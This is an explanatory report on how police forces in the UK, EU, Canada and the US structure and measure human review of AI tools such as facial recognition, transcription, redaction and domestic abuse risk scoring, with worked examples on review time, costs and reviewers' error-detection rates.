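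The lower court was reassured that officers checked each match before approaching anyone. The Court of Appeal found this insufficient for two reasons. The equality duty concerns the process a public body follows, so checking individual matches cannot replace an inquiry into bias. People also make mistakes, especially when they think they recognise a face.

A recent arrest shows why the second reason matters. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective search (one that compares a stored image with police records) wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.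 The force also told Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology might have contributed. If the officers did compare the faces and were free to reject the match, their involvement was probably meaningful in the data protection sense, even though they accepted a wrong match.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, finding that the revised policy put sufficient legal constraints on the force's use of the technology, as Biometric Update reports. Shaun Thompson, whom the force stopped after its cameras matched him to a picture of his brother, brought the case with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The ruling helps forces with similarly tight policies, but it doesn't weaken what the Court of Appeal said in *Bridges* about officers' checks, because the High Court cannot overrule a higher court.

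### The proposed law on facial recognition

The government accepts that the present rules are scattered and plans a new statute on biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies". Its consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The King's Speech in May placed the new legal framework in a Police Reform Bill. The Home Office published its plans on 4 November 2026 in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*.

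The plans include a new independent body that would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office said this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The technology would need rigorous independent testing for bias, so suppliers' assurances would no longer be enough. This would make much of the equality ruling in *Bridges* an explicit rule. The plans also include a statutory code of practice, and the police could use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people "could be present".

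Twelve digital rights groups want a tighter rule, Computer Weekly reports in *Civil society*. They are asking for a detailed justification that the wanted person *will* be at the location, and for a judge or independent authority to approve each deployment. Showing that someone *will* be at a location is much harder than showing that they *could* be, since almost anyone could be in a busy shopping street.

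The Home Office's announcement contains little about the officer who checks the match. It quotes a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who praises "a real police officer making the final decision", but it includes no standard for how that officer should decide. The code may include one. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code, and whether the new body will have the resources it needs. He asked this before ministers had put the bill to Parliament, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) into police technology, which opened on 25 November, will examine the government's wider proposals for how forces adopt the technology.

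Until Parliament passes the bill, forces have to work with existing law. The new statute would probably not cover transcription, redaction or most risk scores, so the Data Protection Act would remain the main source of rules for those tools.

### What the EU requires of the overseer

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Its high-risk list includes police uses such as remote biometric identification and tools that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim of crime.

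Article 14 mainly requires the builder to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Finally, the overseer must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it.

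Article 26 requires the user, here the police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So a well-designed override button is not enough if the force assigns it to a new recruit who would be too afraid to press it.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator. Separate checks matter because a second officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match is not giving an independent opinion.

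However, the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Such systems are most likely to be used in these fields, so the exception may remove the Act's strictest human check where it matters most. Even in a country that uses the exception, a separate rule bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system, whether it works live or on stored images.

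The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A British force does not have to follow the Act, and it need not wait for that date to ask for the controls the Act requires. Suppliers that sell in the EU will have to build those controls anyway, so asking for them takes a force little effort.

### Two hundred risk scores in an hour

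Suppose a sergeant has a queue of domestic abuse reports, each with a risk score from a triage tool. A high score means a visit that day, and a low one means a phone call later in the week. The sergeant can change any score, but in one hour she approves 200 and changes none, spending an average of 18 seconds on each.

The first question under the Data Protection Act is whether these decisions are significant. At least some are, because a low score can leave someone in danger without a visit. Perhaps none would be if officers visited everyone the same day and the score only set the order. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody if they can't reliably tell in advance who will be seriously affected.

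The sergeant meets some of the ICO's criteria. She acts before the decision takes effect, has the authority to change it, and may be well trained. But it is very hard to see how she could take the relevant data into account in 18 seconds, when a single report may refer to years of earlier incidents. The decision also relies heavily on profiling, which counts against her review. Her approval looks like the "token review" that the ICO rules out, so the decisions are probably automated.

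The best counterargument is that an average can mislead. The Act sets no minimum time. The sergeant might pass 150 straightforward cases in five seconds each, which would leave her 57 seconds for each of the other 50. That is a more sensible use of her hour, and 57 seconds might be enough for a few short reports. But the ICO applies its test to each decision, so the time she spends on the 50 doesn't help the other 150 meet it. If she changed no scores, that would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't be decisive, since the tool might have been right every time.

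If the decisions are automated, the force may still be acting lawfully, but it must either provide the four safeguards or show that an exemption applies and have somebody reconsider the decisions properly. At five minutes a case, reconsidering 200 cases would take almost 17 hours. The force would also need a legal basis under section 50B wherever the scores drew on health or other sensitive data, which could be the harder problem.

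The equality duty considered in *Bridges* does not depend on how long the sergeant spends on each report. Even if she spent an hour, she would see one case at a time and could easily miss that the tool tended to underrate the danger to, say, women who spoke little English. The force has to investigate that across many cases and cannot rely on her approvals instead.

The tool might meet Article 14 of the EU's rules, which requires that a system allow effective oversight, because it has a working override. The force would be more likely to breach Article 26, since a sergeant with 18 seconds per case arguably lacks the "support" that overseers must have. The two-person rule would not apply, because it covers only biometric identification.

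EU data protection law could apply to the scores more directly. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A sergeant who accepts 200 scores out of 200 seems to be drawing strongly on them. The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

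None of these laws sets a number of cases per hour, so a force has to set one itself. It could time experienced officers as they properly review a sample of reports, and use the result to limit the size of the queue. If officers can't review every report at that pace, the force could change how it uses the score. For example, it could use the score only to decide which reports an officer reads first, and let nobody downgrade or close a case until an officer has read it in full.

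## Matching the human check to the risk

The law sets a minimum level of human checking for decisions that could seriously harm someone. Above that minimum, and for tools that make no decisions about people, such as redaction software, a force has to choose its own checks. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, wants "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. A force still has to work out what a lighter or stricter check consists of.

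### Six checks, from light to strict

| Check | What the person receives | What the person must do | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | A random share of the outputs, usually after use | Compare each with its source and record the errors | Later errors, by getting the tool corrected or withdrawn |
| Human on the loop | A live view of the tool at work | Watch for trouble and step in | Anything that has not yet taken effect |
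| Review of every output | Each output and its source, before use | Accept, correct or reject it | Any single output |
| Review plus independent evidence | The output, its source and evidence from elsewhere | Find support that does not come from the tool | Any action that rests on the tool alone |
| Two independent reviewers | The output and its source, but not the other person's verdict | Decide separately | The action, unless both agree to it |
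| No use | Nothing from the tool | Do the work another way | The tool as a whole |

A sample has to be random. If staff choose the files themselves, they will tend to pick short ones and skip the long, messy ones where redaction software is more likely to make mistakes.

Someone monitoring a tool can stop an action only if they have time to step in. A supervisor can pull an urgent call out of the 101 queue while the caller is still waiting, but cannot intervene if the software also closes online crime reports the moment they arrive. A force that relies on live monitoring may have to slow the tool down, for example by holding every closure for ten minutes.

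Reviewing every output does little good if the reviewer can't compare it with the source. An officer who reads a transcript without the recording will notice gibberish, but will probably miss a fluent sentence that is missing the word "not".

For high-stakes decisions, the law firm DLA Piper suggests a second reviewer, escalation to senior management or a tie-breaker. Where one mistake would be worse than the other, the force should require both reviewers to agree before it takes the more dangerous course, so no tie-breaker is needed. For example, two officers should have to agree on a face match before making an arrest, and agree that a domestic abuse report can wait before delaying a visit.

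The College of Policing refers forces to the UK government's AI playbook for when not to use a tool at all. The playbook's examples of inappropriate use include AI working on its own in high-risk, high-impact situations, which does not rule out using the same tool with a person involved.

The table lists the checks in order of how demanding they are, but a more demanding check is not always better. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. Checking against evidence from another source is less likely to lead to that mistake.

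### Detroit's rule on independent evidence

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security camera to an old driving licence photo of him. Detectives had then shown a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked him out.

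The line-up added almost no evidence for the match, even though a witness had now nominally confirmed it. A face search returns people who look like the person in the image, so a witness who sees one of them beside a few strangers will probably choose that person, guilty or not.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a result plus a line-up that followed directly from it. Before holding such a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

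The rule depends on what counts as independent. A workable test is whether the software's choice of person could have produced the evidence by itself. The line-up fails this test, but phone records placing the suspect at the shop would pass, as would finding the watches in his house. In the case of Alvi Choudhury, the Southampton engineer whom police linked to a burglary in Milton Keynes, the rule would have required evidence other than his face that tied him to the burglary. It would not have been enough for officers to compare the photographs themselves.

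With live facial recognition, the police already want the person on the watchlist, and the officer has to find out whether the passer-by is that person. The officer can do this in a few minutes with a document or a fingerprint scan, so the rule takes less time to follow in the street than in a detective's office.

The settlement binds only Detroit and covers one technology, but the same idea suits a domestic abuse score, which a reviewer cannot check against a recording.

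### What a policy entry has to specify

If a policy prescribes only "human review" for a tool, the reviewer has to guess almost everything else. For transcripts of suspect interviews, a usable entry might be:

> The officer who led the interview checks the transcript before it goes on the case file or into any other software. The officer has the full recording, linked to the text, and is allowed one and a half times the recording's length for the check. The officer can correct any passage, or reject the transcript and order a manual one, without asking a supervisor. The system logs the officer's name, the time spent and every change.

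The entry starts with a specific role, because everyone can easily neglect a duty that belongs to the whole team. Peel Regional Police, west of Toronto, divide the duties in their facial recognition directive among uniformed officers, an analyst, a detective sergeant who coordinates the system, an inspector and the director of IT.

Choosing who should do the check can be difficult. The officer who led the interview remembers what the suspect said, but may also want an admission, and a missing "not" could turn a denial into one. A colleague would have less of a stake in the case but no memory of the interview. Using the interviewing officer is acceptable because the defence or a supervisor can later check the officer's corrections against the recording.

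The moment matters because correcting a transcript does nothing for a summary that other software has already made from it.

The officer should have enough time to play the whole recording and replay the unclear parts. If the policy doesn't specify a time, it will depend on the workload and will probably be too short. DLA Piper warns that high volume can quietly turn a tool that supports decisions into a "de facto decision-making engine". Managers can also use the specified time to work out how many transcripts they can reasonably expect from one officer in a shift.

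Reviewers need real authority to reject an output. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises an earlier EDPS report, which recommended that reviewers be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". For a police officer, the repercussion may be as minor as a sergeant asking why the transcripts are always late. Even so, an officer who needs permission to reject an output but not to accept it will usually accept it. The entry also has to specify how the work gets done after a rejection, in this case by manual transcription.

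The record should include the changes as well as the final text. DLA Piper recommends analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the tool itself. For instance, if officers keep correcting the same local place names, the supplier may be able to fix the tool's errors.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has tied human involvement to risk for longer than most governments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, a department completes a questionnaire that determines an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). In the 2023 version, software could make decisions by itself at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision, and people had to be able to intervene at specific points in the process.

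The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the changes, kept the division between Levels II and III and gave more detail on both. Up to Level II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. From Level III up, they also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The draft would have departments document overrides and complaints and use them to find and correct problems.

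The scoring has a weakness for anyone thinking of copying the scheme, because good answers about safeguards can lower a project's risk level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Level III starts at 51% of that maximum. Another 41 questions cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and audit trails. A department that scores at least 80% on those gets 15% off its risk score.

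Suppose a system scores 95 points for risk, or 56%. This puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction for measures such as consultation and audit trails lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts the system at Level II, where software could decide alone. Those measures deserve some credit, but they don't replace a person who can reject a wrong output. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which can also lower the level. A police force would do better to treat an unknown as a high risk until it has the answer.

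The Directive covers only part of police work. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and to administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not cover city forces such as Toronto's. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, has assessed some of its systems under the process.

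Some of the guide's examples resemble policing, such as launching an investigation into someone's conduct and using facial recognition to select people for additional scrutiny. The Directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score or a summary. But the Directive exempts national security systems, and the guide is written mostly for departments that deliver services to "clients". That term doesn't fit a suspect under arrest well, and none of the guide's examples settles whether the Directive covers arrests.

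Even where the Directive applies, it may require only a light check. The Government of Canada has published an assessment of Griffeye, software that investigators use to sort large collections of images and video. The requirements in the assessment, which include documentation for training but no special approval, match those of Level II in the 2023 version of the Directive. At that level, no person has to make the final decision. This may be reasonable if the software only sets the order in which an investigator sees the images, but much less so if it filters out images that nobody then reviews.

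### Toronto and the Policing Project

The Toronto Police Services Board starts from the opposite position. It classes any application without a qualified human in the loop as an Extreme risk, the highest of its five classes, and bars the police from adopting it. That person must evaluate the tool's recommendation before anyone takes consequential action, and is accountable for the decision. They must also be able to compare the input data with the output, so an officer who sees only the score would not qualify.

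Canada's Directive changes the human role as the risk rises, while Toronto keeps that role the same and changes how closely the board supervises the tool. The chief needs the board's approval for a High or Moderate risk tool but only has to inform the board about a Low risk one. After full deployment, the chief monitors a High risk tool for 24 months and a Moderate risk one for 12. A tool counts as at least Moderate risk if the reviewer may have difficulty noticing its failures.

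Toronto's approach is simple, and nobody can avoid it by answering a questionnaire well. But it leaves little room for checking only a sample of files. For example, sending redacted papers to the defence is arguably consequential, in which case someone would have to check every file.

Toronto also bans some tools even with a human in the loop, including any that predict how likely a person is to offend or reoffend. The ban would seem to cover a domestic abuse tool that ranks reports by the chance of another assault. The case for banning such a tool is that a reviewer cannot see whether a prediction is wrong. However, someone still has to rank the reports, and a tired officer's ranking is also a prediction. A strict check on the tool seems better than a ban if the force can show that the tool ranks reports more accurately than its officers do.

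*Police AI Policies*, a set of model provisions for US forces from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, divides tools into only two groups. The provisions cover tools that help investigate or respond to crime or help write police reports, and exclude purely administrative tools, such as scheduling software. Clear cases are easy to sort, but redaction software is hard to place.

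The provisions don't set different levels of human checking within the group they cover. An officer who submits an AI-drafted report must include a disclaimer and certify having reviewed it for accuracy. The force must tell the prosecutor which AI systems it used in the investigation and what each one did, and must audit its system logs every year. The certificate makes the officer responsible for errors, which will lead some officers to read more carefully. But the certificate doesn't require anyone to watch the body-worn video, so an officer can honestly certify a draft after checking it only against memory.

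### One rule for every tool in Surrey and Sussex

Surrey Police and Sussex Police's shared *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, dated 26 February 2026, requires staff to retain "human challenge and oversight" in "all use of AI" and to have enough training to spot errors. It doesn't set levels of oversight or specify who should provide the challenge or when. Most English policies that need a scale of oversight will probably start from a similar position.

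Staff cannot follow the rule literally, because the policy's examples of AI include text editors and autocorrect, and no officer will challenge every corrected spelling. Staff therefore have to decide for themselves which outputs need real scrutiny, although the College expects the force to decide this.

The policy is stricter about large language models, which it classes as high-risk along with chatbots. Staff must work through a flowchart before using one. Before using one to support operational decisions or write documents that may enter the criminal justice system, they must also consult the people who run the process and the legal and information management teams. The appropriate risk owner must then sign off the use. These steps all come before the tool produces anything, and officers have no instructions for checking a statement it drafts.

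The policy's most specific passage on oversight is for the forces' own IT security staff. They must not become over-reliant on AI-based security systems, and should consider building in human checkpoints to verify those systems' recommendations. This focus makes sense because the digital, data and technology team wrote the policy, and its scope excludes legal questions other than those on cyber security.

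The policy covers the other three parts of the College's requirement unevenly. For quality assurance, it calls for extensive testing, including on different groups of people, and continued monitoring of outputs for bias. In case a tool fails, it calls for a tested way to halt the tool immediately and incident plans that staff rehearse. It includes a procedure for reporting data breaches but no general way for officers to raise concerns that a tool is getting things wrong.

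One advantage of a broad rule is that it covers tools nobody has thought of yet. An officer who finds a new AI feature in familiar software already has a duty to challenge it, without waiting for a committee. The police policy in London, Ontario, is similarly broad and requires "meaningful human oversight", according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. Such a rule works best as a default until the force has written a proper entry for the tool. Surrey and Sussex could add these entries to the register they already keep of their AI systems and the decisions that result from them.

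### Checks for the five tools

The checks below are suggestions, and the tiers are the illustrative ones from earlier.

| Use and tier | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting case papers for the defence (Medium) | Full review of files that contain a protected address or identity; sampled review of the rest | Most errors are trivial, and the dangerous ones should be concentrated in a few files |
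| Transcribing a suspect interview (High) | Review of every transcript against the recording | The recording survives, and checking is faster than typing |
| Ranking domestic abuse reports (High) | An officer reads every report, and uses evidence other than the score before letting a victim wait | The score has no source to compare it with, and the worst error is doing nothing |
| Drafting an officer's report of an arrest (High) | The officer checks every draft against the video; a second person separately checks any account of force or of a confession | The officer was there, but has an interest in how the account reads |
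| Live facial recognition (High) | An officer reviews every alert, and confirms identity by something other than the face before an arrest | The harm is immediate, and a second look at the same face may repeat the mistake |

The tier shows how much effort a check needs. The form of the check depends on what the reviewer can compare the output with, and on whether the harm comes from acting or from failing to act.

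For domestic abuse reports, the other evidence could be a phone call to the victim or the history of earlier incidents at the address. The history is weaker evidence if the tool has already used it, because the officer may then repeat the tool's reasoning. On a call, the officer can learn something new, such as that the victim's partner has just lost a court case over the children.

### What full review costs

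One objection to strict checks is that they use up the time the tool was supposed to save, which is largely true for redaction.

Suppose a force redacts 1,000 files a month, and that each takes an hour to redact by hand. Rereading a file that software has redacted takes half an hour. As before, the software leaves a dangerous address readable in one file in 10,000, or 1.2 files a year. Suppose also that a tenth of the files carry a warning that they contain a protected address, and that 90% of the dangerous errors occur in those files. All reviews take place before the files leave the force.

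| Check | Reviewer hours a month | Hours saved a month | Dangerous errors caught a year, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random sample | 25 | 975 | 0.06 |
| Full review of flagged files, 5% sample of the rest | 73 | 927 | 1.09 |
| Full review of everything | 500 | 500 | 1.2 |

The random sample would catch a dangerous error about once in 17 years. It won't protect a victim, but it is still worth doing because it shows how often the software makes ordinary mistakes. Reviewing everything gives up half the time saved and, compared with the middle option, catches about one more dangerous error every nine years, for some 45,000 extra hours of work.

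The middle option depends on how many of the dangerous errors are in flagged files. If only half were, full review would catch an extra one roughly every 21 months, at about 9,000 hours of work each. That is still a lot of work, but some forces might think a victim's safety was worth it. It would take less work to improve the flags, or to search every redacted file for addresses the force already knows it has to protect. A search takes seconds, though it can miss a misspelt street or an address in a scanned letter.

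The objection is weaker for the other tools. If typing up an hour of interview takes four hours and checking the software's transcript takes an hour and a half, using the software with full review still saves two and a half hours. Someone should read a domestic abuse report whether or not a tool has ranked it. Live facial recognition already needs officers on the street, and they can review an alert quickly.

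AI-drafted arrest reports are the hardest case. If an officer could write the report in 40 minutes and the video of the arrest lasts 45, checking the draft against the whole video takes longer than writing the report. The officer could replay only the important parts, such as the use of force and what the suspect said, and check the rest from memory. But an officer relying on memory can easily miss a plausible detail that the software made up, particularly at the end of a long shift. If a trial shows that officers miss too many errors this way, the police force should let them write arrest reports themselves and use the software for lost property reports.

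## How often reviewers catch errors, and what helps them

Requiring a person to check every output sounds thorough, but the check is only as good as its *detection rate*, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch. The errors they miss go on to the case file, the prosecutor or the officer in the street. A simple formula shows how many there will be:

> surviving errors = tool's error rate × (1 − detection rate)

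If a tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 2% of the outputs are still wrong after review. If a more accurate tool gets 1% wrong but its reviewers catch 30% of the errors, 0.7% are still wrong.

### Whether near-perfect tools are more dangerous

The PROBabLE Futures researchers warn that people may stop checking a tool once it is almost always right, making its rare errors more likely to get through and do serious damage, according to Northumbria University. The table below uses the formula to test this warning, with invented rates and 10,000 outputs per row.

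| Tool's error rate | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 5% | 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 30%, each error becomes 3.5 times as likely to get through. But the number of errors that get through per 10,000 outputs falls from 200 to 70. Without any checking, the better tool would leave 100 errors, half as many as the worse tool leaves after careful review.

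The tool with a 5% error rate is the most worrying. It makes half as many errors as the worst tool, but its reviewers have relaxed as if it were nearly perfect, and they miss 350 errors. So the warning applies more to fairly good tools than to almost perfect ones.

The table treats all errors as equal, but some do more harm than others. A force that trusts its transcription tool may move it from shoplifting statements to rape interviews. If the average error that reviewers miss then does about three times as much harm, the total harm is about the same as with the worse tool. Using the better tool on three times as many cases would have much the same effect. A force should therefore be most careful about review when it extends a successful tool to a new use, and it should grade the tool's risk again at that point.

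### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed errors, but some errors are so hard to see that an unbiased reviewer would miss them too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) links automation bias to people's ordinary habits of saving effort, relying on rules of thumb, being less critical of sources they like, and assuming that a system's answers follow some logic.

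Reviewers often make mistakes when comparing unfamiliar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a photograph and a set of possible matches that software had picked from a large passport database, and asked them to decide whether any showed the same person. Participants made errors more than half the time with adults and more than 60% of the time with children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate but still made many mistakes.

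This task is close to a retrospective police search, like the one that led to the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. A live alert should be easier to check, because the officer compares one person with one picture and can ask that person questions.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

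Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, found the same pattern with faces. People who compared pairs of photographs missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when half were. Letting people correct their answers or take a second look did not solve the problem. An officer who has seen a long run of correct facial recognition alerts is in a similar position, and telling them to be more careful may not help much.

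Beck and colleagues studied a task closer to checking a document. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

The participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits. They caught 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. The police equivalents might be, in the same order, a misspelt street name, a remark attributed to the wrong speaker, and a summary that leaves out the one fact that makes a claim of self-defence plausible.

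In one respect, these rates probably overstate how many errors a real reviewer would catch, because errors were common in the experiment, making up more than half of the figures that counted. But the participants were online workers with no stake in the result, and a detective who knows the case might do better. Because every participant saw a suggested figure, the experiment can't show how many misses were due to automation bias and how many to the difficulty of the task.

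The differences between types of error matter for the near-perfect tool because fixing the errors that reviewers catch most easily lowers their detection rate. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors, of which 80 are swapped digits and 20 involve the rules. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch 72 of them. If the supplier then fixed the swapped digits, the detection rate would drop from 72% to 31%, even with reviewers working as hard as before. They would miss about 14 errors instead of 28. A force that saw only the falling detection rate might wrongly blame its officers for complacency.

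Evidence on police officers is thinner. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him, but the memo gives no figure for how many they missed. The officers had never been trained to edit AI-generated text, and they might have been more careful with a real case.

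### When reviewers add errors

Reviewers can also change something that was right, which the formula does not account for. In one of the tables that Beck and colleagues used, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

When a tool is very accurate, even a low rate of wrong corrections can outweigh the good ones. If a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers correct 30, 70 errors remain. If the reviewers also wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they add 99 errors, for a total of 169, compared with 100 without review. In this example, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers wrongly change more than about 0.3% of the correct outputs.

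Officers are unlikely to introduce errors when they correct interview transcripts, because they can replay the passage before changing it. An officer who overrides a risk score could easily be wrong, having only their own opinion to rely on. A force that counts overrides as proof of healthy oversight needs to find out how many of them were right.

### Linked tools

Errors are harder to control when one tool's output goes into another. Suppose a force uses three tools to transcribe Polish interviews, translate the transcripts and summarise the translations, and each tool gets 95% of cases right. If the errors are independent, all three tools get about 86% of cases right (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the other 14% contain at least one error.

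The three tools' errors may not be independent. If all three failed on the same noisy recordings, only 5% of cases would be affected, and if they never failed on the same case, 15% would be. So 14% is close to the worst possible result if each tool is right 95% of the time. But the 95% figure probably comes from tests on clean input, and a summariser is unlikely to do as well with a faulty translation.

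Reviewers miss more errors when they check only the final summary. If a reviewer checks each stage against its own source and catches 80% of the errors, about 3% of cases still contain one. If the reviewer checks only the summary against the translation, with the same 80% success rate, about 11% do. Comparing the summary with the translation can't reveal that the original transcript left out a "not". To catch that, someone has to check the transcript against the recording, and for an interview in Polish that person has to understand Polish.

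Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four AI systems on 27 publicly released recordings from UK officers' body-worn cameras, 118 minutes in all. The best system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. If a later summarising stage turns "he says he hit him" into a confession by the wrong person, nothing in the summary looks odd to a reviewer. The recordings were deliberately chosen to be hard and over-represent serious incidents and edited footage, so the error rate for routine recordings may well be lower.

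People can also pass on AI errors. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a workshop that PROBabLE Futures, the NPCC and the Home Office held in November 2025. One participant worried that an officer who took over a case from another would treat an error in an AI summary as established fact. The paper also cites West Midlands Police, whose chief constable apologised in January 2026 after an AI error had helped to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv.

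An invented detail can make a weak case look stronger, and Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* that it can also wreck a strong case if the defence finds it and uses it to cast doubt on an honest witness.

### What helps reviewers catch more

One remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the tool's. For example, a sergeant would read a domestic abuse report and record a grade before seeing the tool's score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people making decisions about food with AI advice. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a force should expect complaints. It should also review cases where the sergeant and the tool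 disagree, since the sergeant may be wrong.

Another way to help reviewers is to change what they read. In the November workshop, participants who tried video summarisers strongly preferred time-stamped points to a polished narrative. One said people reading a narrative would infer things from it. Time stamps also make checking quicker, because the officer can jump to 14:32 and see whether the suspect reached for his pocket. Ogbonna and colleagues want PoliceAI to set design standards for suppliers that include this kind of deliberate friction.

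So far this is a preference, and nobody at the workshop measured whether people catch more errors with time-stamped points. A time stamp also doesn't guarantee that the event is in the recording. The systems that Mustafa and Husain tested gave every event a start and end time, yet the recording didn't support 13.6% of the best system's events. A reviewer who follows the link would usually discover that, but one who sees a precise time and assumes that somebody has checked it would not. A list of points can't help with an event that the tool left out, because there is no link to click.

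*Planted errors* are a way to measure and improve the detection rate. The force inserts known mistakes into some outputs and checks whether reviewers correct them. This also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. Axon, the US company that makes Tasers and many of the body-worn cameras police use, already has a product that does this, according to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation cautions that Axon's planted errors are unlike those an AI is likely to make, which may limit their value.

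A police force can estimate how many real errors officers missed by combining the number they corrected, which is of little use alone, with the share of planted errors they caught. Suppose officers catch 16 of 20 planted errors in a month and also correct 40 real ones. If the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, officers caught 80% of them, so the tool made about 50 errors and 10 got through. If officers had caught only 10 of the planted errors, the same 40 corrections would mean that about 40 more errors had got through.

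Twenty planted errors is a small sample. Catching 16 of them is consistent with a true detection rate between about 58% and 92%, so the number of real errors that got through could be anything from three or four to nearly 30. A force would get a more precise estimate by pooling results from several months or several teams. It also needs software that reliably removes any planted error the officer misses, because something like an invented knife must never reach a prosecutor.

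The case for limiting workload rests mostly on common sense. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitude. Without that adjustment, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. Neither result shows what happens when a manager cuts a sergeant's queue from 200 cases to 40. But an officer with no time to open the recording will miss almost all the errors that only the recording would reveal, so a limit should help with at least those.

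The amount of work a correction takes also matters. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). For a suspect interview, where a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary query, a force could let the officer flag a doubtful passage with one click and have somebody else fix it. Offering 75p to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was very small.

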